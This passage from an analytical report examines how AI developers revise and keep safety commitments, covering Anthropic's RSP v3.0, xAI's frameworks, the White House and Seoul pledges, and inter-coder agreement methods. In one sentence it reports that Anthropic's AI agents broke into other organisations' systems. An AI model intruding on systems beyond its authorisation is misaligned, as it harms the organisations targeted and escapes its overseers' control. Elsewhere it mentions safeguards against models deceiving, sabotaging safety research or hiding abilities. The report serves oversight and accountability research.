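The exception in the table, which was in a footnote, made all the old commitments conditional in principle, including that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points this out and describes the change as one of starting point. In their account, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if competitors lacked them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has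 a clear lead.

To use the old exception, Anthropic would have had to lower its safeguards and, by its own promise, press the US government to regulate. Outside observers would probably have noticed these steps. Now it can proceed by default, without taking them. The nearest substitute for that signal is in the rules for Risk Reports. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and proceeds partly because its own models add little to that risk, the report must explain that reasoning. The first report to do so would be a good indicator, and an observer could list it today as something to watch for.

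When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) argued that test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. In the policy itself, it added that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. As a further reason, Williams and Freund mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one brought heavy burdens.

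The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report admitting high risk won't get the same reaction if the company carries on. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Still, they ended up more positive than they began, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to report on some internal models.

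The debate focused mostly on the pause, but that was one of 86 material changes in the revision, and Anthropic's account left out 27 of them. In version 2.2, for example, the company had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the only entry was cyber operations. Version 3.0 has no such list, and by mid-March Williams and Freund had pointed out that the references to cyber operations were missing. Later that year it emerged that Anthropic's AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Nothing shows that the list would have prevented the break-ins, so calling its deletion a missed warning would overstate the evidence, but changes like this can be overlooked when the debate is about one famous promise.

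In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises that it "will record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". The Change Log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them links to a summary elsewhere. The promise may apply only to later updates, and the next four came with redlines.

An observer who started with version 2.2 would miss an earlier loosening. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it committed instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", using temporary measures that had to be equally protective. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

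### The thresholds xAI dropped

In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, with a maximum score for each. The company wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" its Grok models stayed within these limits, but the limits were placeholders. The entry for a test of practical virology, for example, was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI planned to publish a version with the real numbers within three months.

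xAI's next version came six months later, in August. According to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the biggest change was that the new policy dropped the draft's evaluation thresholds. That seems right about limits on dangerous capabilities but too broad about numerical limits in general, because the December 2025 version, as quoted by Zhu, still required a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK before it could be deployed. By June 2026, xAI had replaced this requirement with a general commitment to judge whether each risk was acceptable.

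xAI may have had a defensible reason for dropping the capability limits. For four of the six tests, the draft also gave the score of an existing model, and all four scores were above the suggested limit. The best models already scored 35.4% on the virology test, more than twice the 15% in the draft. To stay within the limits, a new Grok model would have had to refuse or fail questions that its rivals could answer, and some of those questions might have been harmless.

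That explanation is a guess, because xAI has not publicly explained any of its revisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company found the tests uninformative, found the limits too burdensome or objected to the whole exercise. Anthropic loosened a more important promise, but it gave reasons that outsiders can dispute.

### Adaptation or retreat

If a company has learned that it won't keep a promise, weakening the text can be more honest than leaving it unchanged, which would mislead everyone who relies on it. Williams and Freund defend version 3.0 partly on this ground. They see three options for a company that couldn't meet its old standards: it could pause and fall behind, use the exception and be tempted to play down the risk, or drop the promise openly, which they prefer.

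The argument depends on what Anthropic would have done if it had kept the promise, which nobody can now observe. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. If they were right, dropping the promise changed little inside the company and corrected a false impression outside it; otherwise, it removed a real constraint. Either way, an observer who had counted on the promise should now expect less restraint.

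A text can also become weaker because the company knows more. The following evidence would help separate that kind of adaptation from a retreat.

| Evidence | Suggests adaptation | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A finding that outsiders can check | None, or only that competitors do less |
| Timing | Long before the promise would apply | Just before a model would trigger it |
| Replacement | Another promise that is at least as easy to check | Nothing, or goals the company may miss freely |
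| Other changes | Some commitments become stronger | Almost all become weaker |
| Way back | Stated conditions for restoring the promise | None |

The evidence on version 3.0 is mixed by these tests. Anthropic gave reasons, some of which outsiders can check, and stated when it would delay again. It replaced the pause partly with Risk Reports, which have a timetable, and partly with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It says it made the change before reaching the higher levels, but concedes that some models had clearly approached its thresholds. Anthropic weakened, moved or removed 56 existing commitments, strengthened only four and added 26 new ones.

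By the same count, xAI's August 2025 revision compares well with Anthropic's, with 17 commitments loosened and ten strengthened. A monitor relying on counts would therefore judge Anthropic's revision the greater retreat, even though xAI explained none of its changes. Counts help find changes, but a coder has to judge how important each one is.

For version 3.0, I would enter the assumed direction of risk as "up", with low confidence, and note what would change that entry. Adaptation would become more plausible if Anthropic delayed a powerful model under the new rules. If it soon released a model that it would have held back under version 2.2, that would point to retreat.

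## Checking whether a commitment was kept

A developer can leave a promise unchanged for years without keeping it, so the coder needs to record what the developer did as well as how the promise was worded. For each commitment, the coder looks for evidence of the developer's conduct over a stated period and enters one of six findings.

### Six findings and the evidence for each

| Finding | Evidence needed | Example |
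|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it promised every time the promise applied | All 16 companies that made commitments to the White House from 2023 joined a forum on safety standards, as promised |
| Partly kept | It did some of what it promised, or did it late | OpenAI has embedded outside assessors, but with less than the "employee-like access" Altman pledged |
| Broken | The promise applied, the deadline passed, and the developer didn't act | Mistral AI had no safety framework by the Paris summit |
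| Not yet due | The deadline hasn't passed, or the trigger hasn't occurred | Anthropic's next Risk Report, four months after the last one |
| Not applicable | The promise doesn't cover this developer or model | A promise to watermark images, for a company whose models produce only text |
| No public evidence | A documented search found nothing either way | OpenAI's promise of a programme to detect insider threats, as of December 2024 |

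The fields that describe each commitment (actor, action, trigger, deadline and exception) give the coder an order of work.

1. Does the promise cover this developer and model? If not, or if a stated exception applied, enter "not applicable" with the reason.
2. Has the trigger occurred and the deadline passed? If not, enter "not yet due".
3. Is there public evidence of what the developer did? If not, enter "no public evidence", unless the promise was to publish something.
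4. Does the evidence cover every part of the promise? The answer separates "kept", "partly kept" and "broken".

It often takes less evidence to show that a developer broke a promise than that it kept one. A single release without an outside test breaks a promise to have every model tested externally, but confirming that the promise was kept requires checking every release in the period. If the only evidence is the company's own statement, the entry should read "kept, by the developer's account". A company should not get credit for keeping a promise to pause if the conditions for a pause never arose.

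Coders should judge conduct against the text in force on the day the developer acted. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakening of pause commitments "moving the goalposts". If a coder checked only the latest text, a developer could keep a perfect record by deleting each promise just before it came due. A developer can't cancel a promise it made to governments, such as the Seoul commitments, by editing its own framework.

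For decades, political scientists have graded how well governments keep the promises they make at summits. The G20 Research Group uses a scale from -1 to +1, where +1 is full compliance, and assesses a fixed period between two summits. People monitoring AI developers could also use a fixed period, which makes it clear which promises were due. The scale is harder to apply to AI developers because governments carry out many promises through laws and budgets that anyone can look up, while a company's security practices may leave no public record.

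### Why missing evidence is not a breach

Suppose ten of a developer's promises are due. Public evidence shows that it kept four and broke one, and outsiders can't tell what happened to the other five. If the coder records those five as broken, the developer appears to have kept 40% of its promises. If the coder leaves them out, it appears to have kept 80%. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so the best summary is that range and a list of the five unknowns.

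A company may have innocent reasons for not saying whether it kept a commitment. Many commitments don't require public reporting, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Recording silence as a breach would reward the companies that publish most, whatever they do in private. It would also make the record less useful for early warning, because a real breach wouldn't stand out if half the entries were marked "broken".

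Coders shouldn't treat a company's silence about a commitment as compliance, since a company that has broken a promise has a good reason to keep quiet about it. They can ask the company and record its answer or refusal. They should also list where and when they searched, so that the next person can tell whether the search was thorough.

"Broken" is the right entry for a promise to publish something if the deadline has passed and a careful search finds no document.

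### The White House commitments, on evidence from 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far the companies' own documents showed they had followed through.

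The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, they split a promise about research on societal risks into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Scoring 16 companies required 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

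A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They considered this fairer because each company controlled its own score, but it also meant that a breach uncovered by a journalist could not lower a score.

The researchers supplemented their own reading with Perplexity, a search service built on language models. For each company and indicator, they asked what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit, then reviewed the linked pages. This is a sensible way to find evidence that a company kept a promise, but a monitor that also wants to find broken promises needs to search separately for failures.

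| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

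OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 4 points (13.3%), although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The mean score was 53.3%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership made companies keep their promises. Large developers have more staff to write documents, and membership itself counted toward the score. It was the only evidence for two of Amazon's 20 points, both for information sharing.

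A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were kept, and that companies report after, say, six months on what they did. In that report, companies could also explain what they would have done without the promise.

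These scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model was o1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent, but it can't update them because it is based on different questions. It ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, the reverse of the White House study's order, but this alone doesn't show that either company's record on the White House commitments has changed.

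### What a zero can mean

In the White House study, a zero can mean either that the documents were inadequate or that the researchers found none. This difference matters for OpenAI's five zeros. The last column gives the entry each would probably receive under the six findings.

| Indicator | What the scorers found | Probable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Programme to detect insider threats | No evidence | No public evidence |
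| Empower trust and safety teams | A safety committee, but no mention of such a team | No public evidence |
| Report limitations | The o1 system card covers safety problems but not limitations in full | Partly kept |
| Help citizens understand AI | A $2 million fund with Microsoft, which the scorers judged too narrow | Partly kept |
| Report appropriate uses | Policies that list only prohibited uses | Broken, if the search was complete |

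Only the last is a likely breach, because it concerns the commitment on public reporting, the only one of the eight under which companies had agreed to make such information public.

Salesforce's zero for internal red-teaming is also easy to misread. The company had reported 19 internal exercises, but the scorers found no evidence that these covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the commitment required. Recording "no public evidence" of that coverage would be accurate, but "broken" would suggest that Salesforce had not done the tests.

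A score of one can also be misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something contradictory. A "partly kept" option would have let scorers record both facts.

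### Points for promises that did not apply

The 92% average for watermarking includes full marks for eight companies that didn't make audio or image models. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

These default points affected the overall ranking. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Removing the four indicators as "not applicable" gives it 20 of 26 points (76.9%) and reduces its lead over Google, which does make image models, from 3.3 percentage points to 0.2. Cohere's score falls from 43.3% to 34.6%.

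A similar default caused an error in the figures for model-weight security. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The conference version by Wang and colleagues has both figures. According to the results section, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. If so, the other five could have earned at most two of the three points each, or 10 of 48 in total, and the average could be no higher than 20.8%, which is below the 22.9% reported.

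The detailed tables in the full version show that the discrepancy comes from Palantir's score. The scorers gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it wasn't a frontier developer. That makes the total 11 of 48 points, or 22.9%. The text lists Palantir among the companies with zero, which makes the total 8 of 48, or 16.7%. Leaving Palantir out, as a score of "not applicable" would require, gives 8 of 45, or 17.8%.

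Palantir's overall score is 46.7% in the study's tables and 36.7% in its text. Without the seven points it received by default for security and watermarking, it has 7 of 23 points, or 30.4%. All three scores are based on the same evidence about the company. If all eight companies without audio or image models received their watermarking points by default, removing those points and Palantir's security points would lower the study's overall average from 53.3% to 49.7%.

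Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does, since a promise to secure model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. Until governments draft commitments that way, the codebook needs a rule that excludes any indicator marked "not applicable" from both the points scored and the points available.

### The Seoul deadline

The deadline for the Seoul frameworks was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

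The tracker assessed how good each framework was as written and, where evidence existed, whether the company had carried it out. This explains why no company earned an A or B, even though six had apparently fulfilled every component. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

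Among the ten that fell short, Mistral had published no framework, xAI had a draft with placeholder limits, and Meta had a framework that the group considered incomplete. The coder would record a finding of "broken" for Mistral and "partly kept" for xAI and Meta. If a company publishes its framework late, the coder should add a new finding with its own date and keep the old one, because the company still missed the deadline.

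Whether a commitment was kept sometimes depends on its wording. The text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* requires a framework "focused on severe risks". A coder therefore has to check whether the narrower documents from IBM and Samsung cover severe risks before giving either company any credit for them.

The tracker described its grades as one opinionated view and warned readers not to take them too seriously. It also questioned whether some frameworks fulfilled the promise at all. Meta limited certain security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google's adoption of its own protocols could depend on what other companies did. This is a good objection, but it concerns the frameworks' strength more than the deadline. A coder can enter "kept" for publishing a framework on time and record the escape clauses with the commitments they weaken.

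*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites the tracker, but readers of such a report may never see the author's warning about the grades. The author planned to update the tracker as companies published or changed their frameworks, so anyone who quotes a grade should give its date.

### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August, about six weeks later. To find out if the delay broke a promise, a coder has to check each promise or legal duty that might have applied.

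| Promise or duty | Finding at launch |
|---|---|
| White House: report publicly on models | Not applicable: xAI didn't sign |
| California SB 53: transparency report | Not applicable: the law took effect in January 2026 |
| Seoul VII: be open about how the commitments are carried out | Partly kept: a draft framework, but no card for this model |
| Seoul I: assess risks before deployment | No public evidence |

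The third entry is debatable, since under the Seoul text companies don't have to report on each model and can withhold some information. The fourth matters more for risk. The missing card meant that outsiders couldn't check whether xAI had run its safety tests, but it doesn't show that xAI skipped them. The card published in August could change this entry if it showed that xAI had run the tests before the launch. Tests run afterwards would be useful but wouldn't fulfil a promise to assess the model before deployment.

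In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, a D for information sharing and an F overall. The grades came a year after xAI launched Grok 4, so they aren't enough to establish what the company did before the launch.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but it couldn't rule this out, so it activated the associated safeguards as a precaution.

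The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required certain safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI appeared to have released one such model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes these safeguards as measures to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI would also have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

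OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but rejected the group's interpretation. The dispute comes down to four questions.

| Question | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When does the framework require the safeguards? | Whenever cybersecurity capability is High | Only when it occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
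| Was the wording clear enough? | If not, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | It was ambiguous, and the system card clarified it |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI can't prove that it didn't, and an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work | No, according to indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts |
| Did OpenAI need the safeguards before release? | Yes | No |
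| **Resulting finding** | **Broken** | **Not applicable** |

Outside opinion is also divided. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier independent commentary on the 2025 version, concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and only for large-scale internal deployment. That uncertainty supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous, but it does not show that OpenAI's interpretation was right.

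OpenAI's position has two weaknesses. First, the company wrote the framework and could have fixed an unclear clause before it mattered for a model, but instead it clarified the clause in that model's system card. Second, OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it relied on indirect tests to conclude that it didn't need the extra safeguards. It was more cautious about cybersecurity, where it activated safeguards because it couldn't rule out High capability.

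The allegation does not require that anyone was hurt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to follow its published plan even if no such harm occurs, and Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars.

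The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked about the case. The right entry as of 10 February 2026 is therefore "disputed: broken on one reading, not applicable on the other", with no official finding. "Partly kept" would be wrong because neither side argued that OpenAI had met half of the requirement, and "no public evidence" would be wrong because the main disagreement is about what the clause means.

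A ruling or a statement from the Attorney General could settle the entry. If OpenAI wrote the autonomy condition into its framework, future models would be easier to judge, but the coder would still have to assess GPT-5.3-Codex against the wording in force when it was released.

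## Measuring whether coders agree

OpenAI and The Midas Project read the same clause of a safety framework and reached opposite conclusions, and two coders could easily do the same. If an entry depends on who coded it, an apparent change in a developer's conduct may only reflect a change of coder. The record's owner can check for this by having two people code the same material and measuring how often they agree.

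### Coding separately before discussing

The coders should work from the same sources and codebook, without seeing each other's answers or discussing a case until both have entered their codes. Coders normally discuss a case until they agree, so agreement measured afterwards will be close to 100% however unclear the rules are. It may only show that one coder is more senior or more stubborn. The owner needs to know whether someone who took no part in the discussion would make the same entry from the codebook alone.

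Discussion is still a good way to settle the final code, and it often reveals a rule that needs rewriting. The record should include both original codes beside the final one, because nobody can calculate the agreement rate without them.

Reviewing another coder's answers is also a weaker check than coding from scratch, since people tend to accept a plausible existing answer. In the study of silent revisions, Zhu checked a sample of 45 entries from the language model's first pass and changed one. But when three new runs of the model coded all 710 commitments without seeing the earlier codes, at least one run disagreed on 249 of them (35%), and Zhu then changed 125 codes for whether the developer had announced a change. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two checks covered different sets of entries.

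### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of judgements on which two coders gave the same code. In the study of the White House commitments, the two coders agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no judgements (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement". But two people tossing coins would agree on about half of such judgements, so much of this agreement could be due to chance.

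Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each gave the same number of positive scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often each coder gave a positive score. Suppose both did so 53.3% of the time, which is the average of the final scores.

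- Chance that both give a positive score: 0.533 × 0.533 = 0.284
- Chance that both give a zero: 0.467 × 0.467 = 0.218
- Expected agreement: 0.284 + 0.218 = 0.502
- Kappa: (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The coders therefore achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Their actual rates may have differed from 53.3%, because that figure comes from after the discussion. But if the discussion changed only the scores on which the two had disagreed, kappa was still between 0.46 and 0.54.

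On a widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, a kappa of 0.51 counts as "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues used "substantial" to describe raw agreement. But a reader who knows the scale would take the word to mean more agreement than the coders achieved.

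The 117 disagreements average about seven of each company's 30 indicators. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic, so a different decision on a single disputed score could have produced a tie. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of disagreement. If two careful readers can't agree on whether a company kept a promise, the promise is probably too vague to hold the company to.

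The team also refined its criteria during scoring, so the 75.6% may combine judgements made under different rules. It is better to finish the rules on practice material and then measure agreement on new material.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is designed for two coders who both code every item, and in its basic form it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works in more situations:

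alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

It can handle any number of coders, because it compares every pair of codes given to the same item. If a coder skips an item, the other codes for that item still count as long as there are at least two.

Alpha can also weight disagreements by how far apart the two answers are. SaferAI's scale for scoring safety frameworks has seven steps: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. In one common version of alpha, each disagreement counts as the squared difference between the scores. Scores of 25 and 50 then count as a disagreement of 625, and scores of 0 and 100 as one of 10,000, or 16 times as much. If the categories have no order, all disagreements count equally, and alpha for two coders is usually close to kappa. For the White House study, on the same assumed rates, alpha is also 0.51.

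In his textbook *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. These limits are conventions, and the right limit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A field that can trigger a public warning should reach 0.800, while a topic label that only helps people search the record could reasonably fall below it.

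In the field for the assumed direction of risk, "down", "none" and "up" have a natural order, but "unclear" has no place in it. The simplest solution is to calculate alpha twice, once with all four values as unordered categories, and once with the three ordered values as a scale, after leaving out any entry that either coder marked "unclear".

### Why rare events need more than one figure

Raw agreement is least informative for rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for early warning. Suppose two coders review 200 changes to safety frameworks and mark each one that withdraws a safety promise.

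| | Coder B: withdrawn | Coder B: not withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: withdrawn** | 2 | 4 |
| **Coder A: not withdrawn** | 4 | 190 |

The two coders agree on 192 of the 200 changes, or 96%. But each coder marks only 3% of the changes as withdrawals, so they would agree on 94.2% by chance (0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97). Kappa is (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or 0.31.

Nearly all the agreement is on changes that neither coder marked as withdrawals. Of the ten changes that at least one coder marked as withdrawals, both marked only two. Each coder marked six, so comparing only their totals would hide the disagreement, but alerts based on one coder's entries would mostly concern different events from alerts based on the other's.

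The same thing happened when Zhu had fresh runs of the model recode the 249 disputed entries. Their answers on whether a change was material matched the existing codes 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43, because 93% of the entries were material and high agreement was therefore likely by chance.

A low kappa for a rare category can also change a lot with a single case. If the two coders in the example had agreed on one more withdrawal, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.48. The record's owner should therefore publish the full table of counts along with raw agreement and kappa. The test sample should include extra cases that look like withdrawals, since a random sample may contain hardly any.

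Codes that are assigned automatically inflate agreement. In Zhu's study, every change in an xAI revision received the code "no changelog", which takes no judgement. The three runs had an alpha of 0.86 on whether developers had announced their changes when all entries were counted, but only 0.76 to 0.80 on the entries that required judgement. In a record of developers, entries marked "not applicable" by default would also inflate agreement, so the calculation should leave them out.

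### Agreeing on what to count

Kappa and alpha apply only when the coders have the same list of items. Zhu gave each run the original list of 710 commitments, so the results can't show whether the runs would have found the same ones on their own. The choice of unit can also change the results substantially. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the share that developers had not fully announced fell from 64% to 49%.

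Two coders of an event record should therefore also take the same batch of sources and each list the events in it. A simple measure of their agreement is the share of all listed events that appear on both lists. If coder A lists 50 events, coder B lists 46, and 40 are on both lists, there are 56 different events and the overlap is 71%. Kappa doesn't work here because nobody can count the non-events that both coders left out. Many mismatches will probably come from the rules on splitting and merging announcements, which the owner can then rewrite.

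### What published studies report

Studies of AI developers vary widely in how they test their coding. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies under which AI companies accept reports of security flaws. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The table compares these two studies with four from earlier sections.

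| Subject | Separate coding | Published agreement | Kappa on assumed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Two people, all 480 scores | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Transparency of developers | Two people, all 1,300 scores | 89.4% | 0.75 |
| Policies on security flaws | Two people, 100 of 422 text units | Kappa 0.816 | Not needed |
| Silent revisions | Language models only | Alpha 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, for two further models | Not needed |
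| Content of safety frameworks | None described | None | Cannot be calculated |
| AI Safety Index | Seven reviewers, not all in every domain | None | Cannot be calculated |

The kappa of 0.75 for the transparency index assumes that both scorers gave points 31% of the time, which was roughly the average before the companies responded. The scorers' raw agreement was 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. It rose to 89.4% in 2025, possibly because the team had rewritten many indicators to specify exactly what a company must disclose. However, chance agreement also changes with the share of points that scorers give, so the raw figures can't show how much of the rise is real.

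The published agreement rate of 89.4% also covers only the initial scores. Companies then clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. These revisions may well have made the scores more accurate.

The kappa of 0.816 is the best result in the table from human coders, but it too covers only part of the work. After the test, Piao and colleagues discussed their disagreements and refined the codebook, and the first author coded the remaining 322 units alone. The kappa therefore measures agreement on an earlier codebook than the one used for most of the results. The team also added four categories to another part of the analysis and relied on discussion rather than a test for these, arguing that clear subheadings left little to interpret. That may be true, but they could have confirmed it with little effort by testing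 agreement on a few dozen documents.

Stelling and colleagues produced the 780 scores in SaferAI's study of safety frameworks. One researcher made the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". The study's account of this process gives no agreement statistic. The study publishes supporting quotes and reasons, so readers can challenge any single score, which few other efforts allow. But readers can't tell from this material how often a new scorer would reach the same result. Any gap between the governance scores and the others could also partly come from differences between the two initial scorers.

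The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so an average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. Some disagreement is expected because reviewers choose their own weights, and the Institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. It could publish the range of grades for each company and domain without naming the reviewers.

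### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of documents cheaply, so a small team will be tempted to use one for most of the coding. Zhu cites two tests of this from 2023. Gilardi and colleagues found that a model given no examples could be more accurate than crowd workers when both were judged against trained annotators. Pangakis and colleagues found that accuracy varied from task to task, so researchers need to check each task against human codes. Models have improved greatly since then, but higher average accuracy doesn't show which categories a particular model gets wrong.

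Several runs of one model share the same training and are likely to misread a rule in the same way, so they aren't independent coders, and their agreement shows mainly that the model is consistent. On announcements, Zhu's three runs agreed much less with Zhu's own codes (an alpha of 0.69 to 0.71) than with one another, because they used "partly announced" far more often than Zhu did.

After Zhu reconsidered the disputed entries, agreement with the runs rose to 0.84 or 0.85. This is weak confirmation, because the runs determined which entries Zhu reconsidered. If Zhu and all three runs had made the same mistake on an entry, nobody would have re-examined it.

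Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 items. On the 33 items where they had to decide how fully a developer had announced a change, their alpha was 0.79 with each other but only about 0.60 with Zhu. With so few items, these figures are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for one runs from 0.30 to 0.82. The overall results were closer, with the two models putting the share of changes not fully announced at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes for the same sample. Disagreements on single entries can partly cancel out in a total, so this level of agreement may be good enough for a study of general patterns but not for an alert about one event.

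Models can also help people find evidence. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six companies and compared its findings with their own team's. Of the 100 indicators for each company, the agent found evidence the team had missed on an average of 13, and missed evidence the team had found on an average of eight. It did better when the evidence was scattered across many pages than when finding it required close reading of a few documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and people often needed expert knowledge to spot this. The team judged the comparison itself, so its members knew which findings were their own.

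Before relying on a model, the record's owner should test it against human coders.

1. Finish the codebook and the model's instructions on practice material, then freeze both.
2. Draw a random sample of new material and add extra cases from rare categories. Some of these should come from sources other than the model's own results, which cannot reveal what it missed.
3. Have two people code the sample separately, without seeing the model's answers. If they can't agree, the rule needs work before anyone can judge the model by it.
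4. Compare the model's codes with the final human codes, and count false alarms and misses for each category.
5. Repeat the test on new material whenever the model, its instructions or the codebook changes.

Overall accuracy isn't enough in the fourth step. If six of 200 changes are real withdrawals and the model misses four of them but makes no other mistakes, it is 98% accurate even though it found only two of the six withdrawals.

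A program can check some of the model's work. Zhu verified 2,130 quoted passages against the original texts. This kind of check catches invented quotations but not wrong interpretations.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability means different coders reach the same answer, and validity means the answer measures what it is supposed to measure. Two people who counted the 2026 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on METR's list would both get five, but they would learn almost nothing about risk from agreeing.

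Zhu considered coding only the strength of each promise's verb. Coders would probably have agreed on this very often, but Zhu rejected the idea because most of the material changes affected something else, such as a promise's scope or the consequences of a test result.

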